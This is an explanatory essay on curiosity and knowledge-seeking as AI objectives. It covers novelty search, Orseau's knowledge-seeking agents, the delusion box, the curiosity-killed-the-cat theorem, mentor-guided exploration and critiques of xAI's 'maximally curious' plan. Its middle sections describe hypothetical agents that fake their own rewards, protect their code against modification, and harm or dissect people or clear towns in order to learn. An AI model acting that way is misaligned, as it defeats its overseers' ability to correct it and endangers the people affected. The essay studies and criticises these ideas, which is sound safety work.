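In the maze, a robot's behaviour meant the place where it finished. Once many robots had finished in the dead end, finishing there was no longer novel, so the program favoured controllers that ended up somewhere else. Novelty search reached the exit in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to it. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded and the closeness-based search almost always failed. Novelty search also did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

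Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, studied the same question using Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of variations. They gave an evolutionary program the objective of recreating pictures that visitors had bred. According to *NOVELEAT*, the program couldn't match the sophistication of the originals. This is evidence against fixed objectives, but not against guidance by human interest, because people had chosen every step on the way to the originals.

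In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman say that one can explore intelligently without an objective, which they describe as a third way between slavishly following objectives and wandering aimlessly. OMNI fits this view, since it uses a language model to judge which next step looks interesting, with no information about where the steps will lead.

Their argument applies to the reward that guides a search, so it doesn't rule out a curiosity objective as the standard by which people judge the search afterwards. Lehman and Stanley could report that novelty search did better only because they knew where the exit was and checked whether the robots had reached it. As in the experiment with the boxes of food, pursuing the standard directly was not the best way to meet it.

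A defender could answer that the exit existed only for the experiment, and that truly open-ended exploration has no exit. People can still judge such exploration in hindsight, as biologists eventually did with Mendel's work. This avoids having to list every valuable discovery in advance, but the judgment may come too late to help anyone choose between two robots today.

### Which differences count

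Novelty search still requires someone to define the distance in the formula. Suppose one robot drives into the dead end and stops. A second does the same but spins 50 times on the way, and a third finishes in a new corridor eight metres from the other two. If distance means how far apart the robots finish, only the third has done something new. If it means the difference in the number of turns, the second robot is the novel one, and a program that keeps controllers like it will breed robots that spin in increasingly varied ways.

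Much of the success in the maze therefore came from a good choice of what to compare. A maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, and the exit is one of them. A search that keeps trying new places has a good chance of reaching the exit without being told which place matters.

*NOVELEAT* identifies large search spaces, where there are many more ways to be different, as a weakness of novelty search. One alternative, described in *surprise search beyond objectives and novelty*, rewards behaviour that is surprising rather than merely new, but the designer still has to decide which features of the behaviour to compare.

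Lehman and Stanley could reply that choosing a distance requires much less of a designer than choosing an objective. This is true in the maze, where the designer can decide to compare finishing places without knowing the route or even where the exit is. It is less clearly true in a house, where a robot could fold the same towel in ten thousand ways and the designer would have to decide whether those count as ten thousand new things or one. OMNI leaves that kind of decision to a language model.

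## Agents that want only knowledge

To avoid deciding which differences count, which truths matter or which tasks will come later, a designer could build an agent whose only aim is to know its world. Theorists have defined such an agent exactly, proved that it learns, and argued that it resists a kind of cheating that other agents are prone to. Elon Musk has proposed something similar as a safe design for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

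### The knowledge-seeking agent

Laurent Orseau set out the design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises reward and considers every environment a computer could simulate. AIXI needs a teacher to define its rewards, and Orseau wanted an agent that didn't.

His agent treats each possible environment as a program and gives each program a prior probability. Let ρ(h) be the total prior probability of all programs that fit the agent's history h of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the agent's utility as

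$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

The agent therefore gains by ruling programs out. Suppose eight programs are equally likely. An experiment that separates four of them from the other four always leaves programs that held half the probability. An experiment that tests only one program leaves an eighth of the probability one time in eight and seven-eighths the rest of the time, for an average of 0.78. The agent therefore chooses the even split.

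This version works only if each program determines its observations exactly. In an environment with real randomness, the agent mistakes noise for information. Orseau said in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by making utility the agent's information gain about which environment it is in. Let w_ν be the probability the agent gives to environment ν, and ν(e | a) the chance of observation e after action a if ν is the real one. Let ξ(e | a) be the average of these chances, weighted by w_ν. The expected gain from action a is

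$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e \mid a)}{\xi(e \mid a)}$$

If the agent already knows that a television shows random pictures, all its hypotheses agree on the chance of each picture. Then ν and ξ are equal, so the logarithm is 0 and the agent gains no information by watching. The full agent applies the same formula to whole sequences of future observations, so it can plan long investigations.

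Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) contrasts it with reward-seekers that have the same kind of prior. Such reward-seekers learn how well their own policy does, but generally not what would have happened if they had acted differently. The knowledge-seeking agent should therefore do very well on measures of model accuracy in the long run.

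The theorem assumes that the agent's list of hypotheses includes the true environment, that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that it finds the best plan. The list can be infinite if its entries can be numbered, so it can include every random environment that a computer can simulate. Finding the best plan is the unrealistic assumption. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can keep revising its choice until it settles on a nearly optimal action, but their proof gives no way to tell when it has settled.

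An agent can also predict well without settling on a single hypothesis. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) gives the example of the theory that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Seeing a green emerald on Wednesday refutes this theory, but not the same theory with a later date.

### The delusion box

Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent can fake a reward but can't fake knowledge, because anything it invents is something it already knows. Ring and Orseau developed this point with a thought experiment. They put a *delusion box* between the agent and the world, a program that can change the agent's observations before they arrive. The agent can rewrite the program at every step. If o^e is what the world sends and d is the current program, the agent observes

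$$o = d(o^e)$$

Ring and Orseau compared how four agents would use the box:

- A reward-maximising agent sets it to report the highest reward forever.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by its observations, writes the shortest sequence of observations that counts as reaching the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent replaces the world with a sequence it can easily predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box.

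The reward-maximising agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. If it assigns probability P to the box existing, and expects an average reward of r̄ (on a scale from 0 to 1) without using it, then using the box is the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its own observations easy to predict, as they would be in a dark room.

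The knowledge-seeking agent could write any sequence, but the sequence would fit every environment that contains a delusion box, so it can't help the agent work out which of those environments it is in. To do that, the agent has to let real observations through.

Ring and Orseau then supposed that the environment could also rewrite the agent's code. Only a change to its code could now interrupt the reward-maximising agent's perfect rewards, so it behaved like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protected its code, but it had to keep learning as well. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

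These arguments are informal, and the researchers mostly present them that way. There are other ways to make the box useless. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that wants the room to be warm then gains nothing from a box that shows it a false thermometer reading. This approach requires an accurate model, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges, and Hibbard considers it impossible if nothing is known about the environment. A knowledge-seeking agent can start out knowing much less about its environment.

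The delusion box shows an advantage of knowledge as an objective. A high score means that the agent has learned about the world, not about observations it made up. But an agent that can't raise its score by faking observations may still do harm in order to learn.

### Curiosity and the cat

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to be certain of eventually acting as well as possible. Let V*_ν be the highest expected future reward that any policy could achieve in environment ν, given the history so far, and V^π_ν the amount that the agent's own policy π achieves. Both discount later rewards and lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment ν,

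$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

where h_{<t} is the history before step t. The weak version only requires the average shortfall to disappear.

This standard is lenient in one respect. It compares the agent with the best policy from where the agent is now, so a robot at the bottom of a pit passes if nothing could do better at the bottom of that pit. Even so, meeting the standard is dangerous:

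1. Suppose a robot keeps having the chance to press a certain button, but presses it three times and then never again.
2. One computable environment is exactly like the real one, except that the fourth press brings the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience so far is the same in both.
3. In that other environment, a robot that never presses the button again keeps falling short of the best policy, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
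4. The same reasoning applies to any number of presses and any other course of action. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to try everything it keeps having the chance to try, and to do so infinitely often.
5. If one of those things destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero.

If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid almost certain destruction only if it eventually stops having recognisable chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself.

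The theorem for strong optimality covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. The event could be a flood in the building or the death of someone inside it. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

The proof assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven" where rewards stay close to the maximum forever, although all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption. It also requires the guarantee to cover every computable environment. If a designer can rule out a prize for the fourth press, the argument fails at the second step. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any state it has left, so that no mistake is permanent, but a robot that falls down the stairs may be permanently damaged.

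Agents that weigh probabilities can avoid the danger by giving up the guarantee. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that such a date exists, and it values each step's reward 10 per cent less than the one before. Trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.59, so the agent should explore. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that the date is yet to come falls to about 1 per cent, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent then stops exploring and will never discover the change if it comes at step 101. AIXI can stop exploring for the same reason, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

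In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one participant found it hard to state a weaker guarantee without returning to expected utility. Asking for good results over a distribution of environments that reflects the agent's purpose already brings expected utility back. Someone would also have to choose that distribution, for example by choosing the tasks for a household robot.

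### What a knowledge-seeker treats as a trap

The theorem is about reward, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that wants only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues say their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap where its actions make no difference, the agent has nothing more to learn.

This protection has limits. Suppose a floor tile is equally likely to be solid or to drop the agent into a sealed pit, and the rest of the building holds 100 bits of information. If the agent steps on the tile first, it gains 1 bit but has a 50 per cent chance of losing the other 100, so it can expect 51 bits. If it leaves the tile until last, it can expect 101. An agent with enough time will therefore explore the rest of the building and then step on the tile.

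If the tile might instead drop a visitor into the pit, the agent can test it and keep learning. Unless the visitor is a source of information, the fall doesn't reduce what the agent can learn, so the agent has no reason to leave that test until last.

### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets someone else do its exploring. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person, and learns from the results. The probability that it does so is

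$$\beta = \sum_{m \ge 1} c_m \sum_{k < m} \min\left(1,\ \frac{\eta V_{m,k}}{m}\right), \qquad c_m = \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here m is the length of a possible period of mentoring, V_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected k steps ago to gain from such a period, and η is a constant. The weights c_m, each counted m times, add up to 1, so β is never greater than 1. Mentee asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor.

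The researchers proved that β falls to zero over time and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor. β falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount from its mentor, it would eventually gain more information than there was to gain.

The test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid where some cells gave rewards and others were traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee had a higher average reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents kept exploring until they fell into traps, but they had no mentor to show them where the traps were, so the test mainly shows how valuable that help is.

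This method is safe only if the mentor has enough time and can be trusted not to cause a disaster. Mentee can do better than its mentor, but the proof guarantees only that it will do as well. If the mentor never goes into the basement, Mentee may not get the evidence it needs to discover a gas leak there. The safety also covers only Mentee's exploration. When Mentee acts by itself, it can still walk into a trap because it has drawn the wrong conclusion from what it has seen.

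Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can recover from most mistakes, and they hope the child will know by adulthood which experiments are too dangerous to try.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

On 14 July 2023, according to *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, Musk and the founding team of his new AI company, xAI, held a public discussion on Twitter. Musk said that the safest approach was probably an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truthful". As Fortune (2023) reported, he reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". With his other remarks from that time, the argument runs roughly as follows:

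1. Musk would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but he doesn't think a pause is realistic.
2. Programming morality into an AI is a poor safeguard. People disagree about whose morality to use, and an AI taught a set of values may flip to the opposite set.
3. A maximally curious AI will try to understand the universe.
4. Humanity is more interesting than the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined.
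5. The AI will protect what it finds interesting and allow it to flourish.
6. A maximally curious AI will therefore be good for humanity.

Musk doesn't spell out the fifth step, but the conclusion depends on it. Scott Alexander attacked it in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He observes that scientists find fruit flies interesting too, but their interest seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, then replace the rest with simulations. It might also lose interest in human happiness after understanding it, just as scientists who had raised colonies of contented rats went back to less pleasant experiments.

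The mathematics of information gain supports this last point. An agent whose initial uncertainty is finite can't expect to gain more information than it was missing at the start, so the amount it can still learn from people, including by harming them, eventually shrinks towards zero. The danger is greater earlier, when the agent still has a lot to learn and harming people is the quickest way to learn it.

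*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related argument that happy, healthy, free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. Suppose an AI can learn 100 bits a day by watching a town, or 120 by clearing the town and building a particle detector on the same land. If it wants only knowledge, it will build the detector. Even if people are more interesting to it than Mars, they are safe only if studying them teaches it more than any other use of their land, materials and energy.

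### The best defence of curiosity

A better argument for Musk's plan is that a patient learner has reason to preserve things. People keep producing new languages, inventions and works of art, and an AI can't know today what it will want to learn about them in a thousand years. An experiment that destroys a civilisation ends that supply, so the AI should postpone it, as the agent in the building postponed stepping on the tile.

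This is a real reason for caution, but it protects people only while nothing else is more informative. It also gives the agent a reason to keep people in existence but no reason to treat them well. A zoo or a set of detailed scans might preserve enough information about them.

Some of Alexander's other objections depend on how the designer defines curiosity. He imagines an AI that replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex, and another that empties the solar system to be certain of every fact about it. The 2013 knowledge-seeking agent would have no motive for either. It gains nothing from noise, and Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent assigns no value to entering a trap just because everything there is easy to predict.

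But nobody knows how to give a real AI that formula as its goal. Alexander points out that developers instead reward behaviour that looks right. An AI rewarded for uncovering lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune may come to want knowledge, or something that only resembles it, and its behaviour in training would look the same either way. *maximal curiousity is not useful* adds that people mostly value truth because it helps them achieve other goals. If an AI values truth for that reason, its safety depends on its other goals.

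Alexander also recommends teaching AI to follow orders first. The owner of an obedient AI can tell it to be maximally curious and then tell it to stop if it begins dissecting people, whereas an AI whose only goal is curiosity might not stop. He isn't persuaded by Musk's worry that an AI's values could flip either, since the same effect could turn a curious AI into one that prefers boring moon dust to people.

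He does sympathise with Musk's reluctance to fix one group's morality in an AI forever, and calls understanding the universe an admirable goal as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. He also acknowledges that Musk's remarks might be a first draft. xAI has since produced a safety framework, which thezvi calls "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

### Limits on learning

Suppose two agents have the same accurate knowledge of how a poison affects people. One worked it out from hospital records, and the other put the poison in a town's water supply. Any measure that depends only on what they know about the poison gives them the same score. Giving more weight to significant truths doesn't help, because the two agents know the same truths. The designer has to specify separately what an agent may do to learn.

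One way is to subtract a penalty for harm. Another is to forbid any plan that is too likely to cause it. If G is the information gained, C the amount of harm, λ the penalty for each unit of harm, and E an event the designer wants to prevent, the two rules are

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G - \lambda C] \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G]\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ P_\pi(E) \le \delta$$

Under the first rule, a large enough discovery can outweigh an injury. With a penalty of 1,000 bits per injury, an experiment that yields 5,000 bits and injures two people still scores 3,000. Under the second rule, the agent must reject the experiment if the chance of injury is above δ, however much it would learn.

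Both rules rely on people to define harm and on the agent to predict it. Cohen and colleagues list other methods of safe exploration, including taking only actions from which the agent can probably return. This last method would keep a robot out of the pit but wouldn't stop it from pushing someone in.

A limit on harm can also conflict with a guarantee of complete exploration. Under the cat theorem, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually either cause a forbidden event or lose the ability to cause it. A designer who wants to prevent the event must therefore put it out of the agent's reach or give up the guarantee, which may leave some questions unanswered. As a child, one of the researchers who proved the theorem wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.
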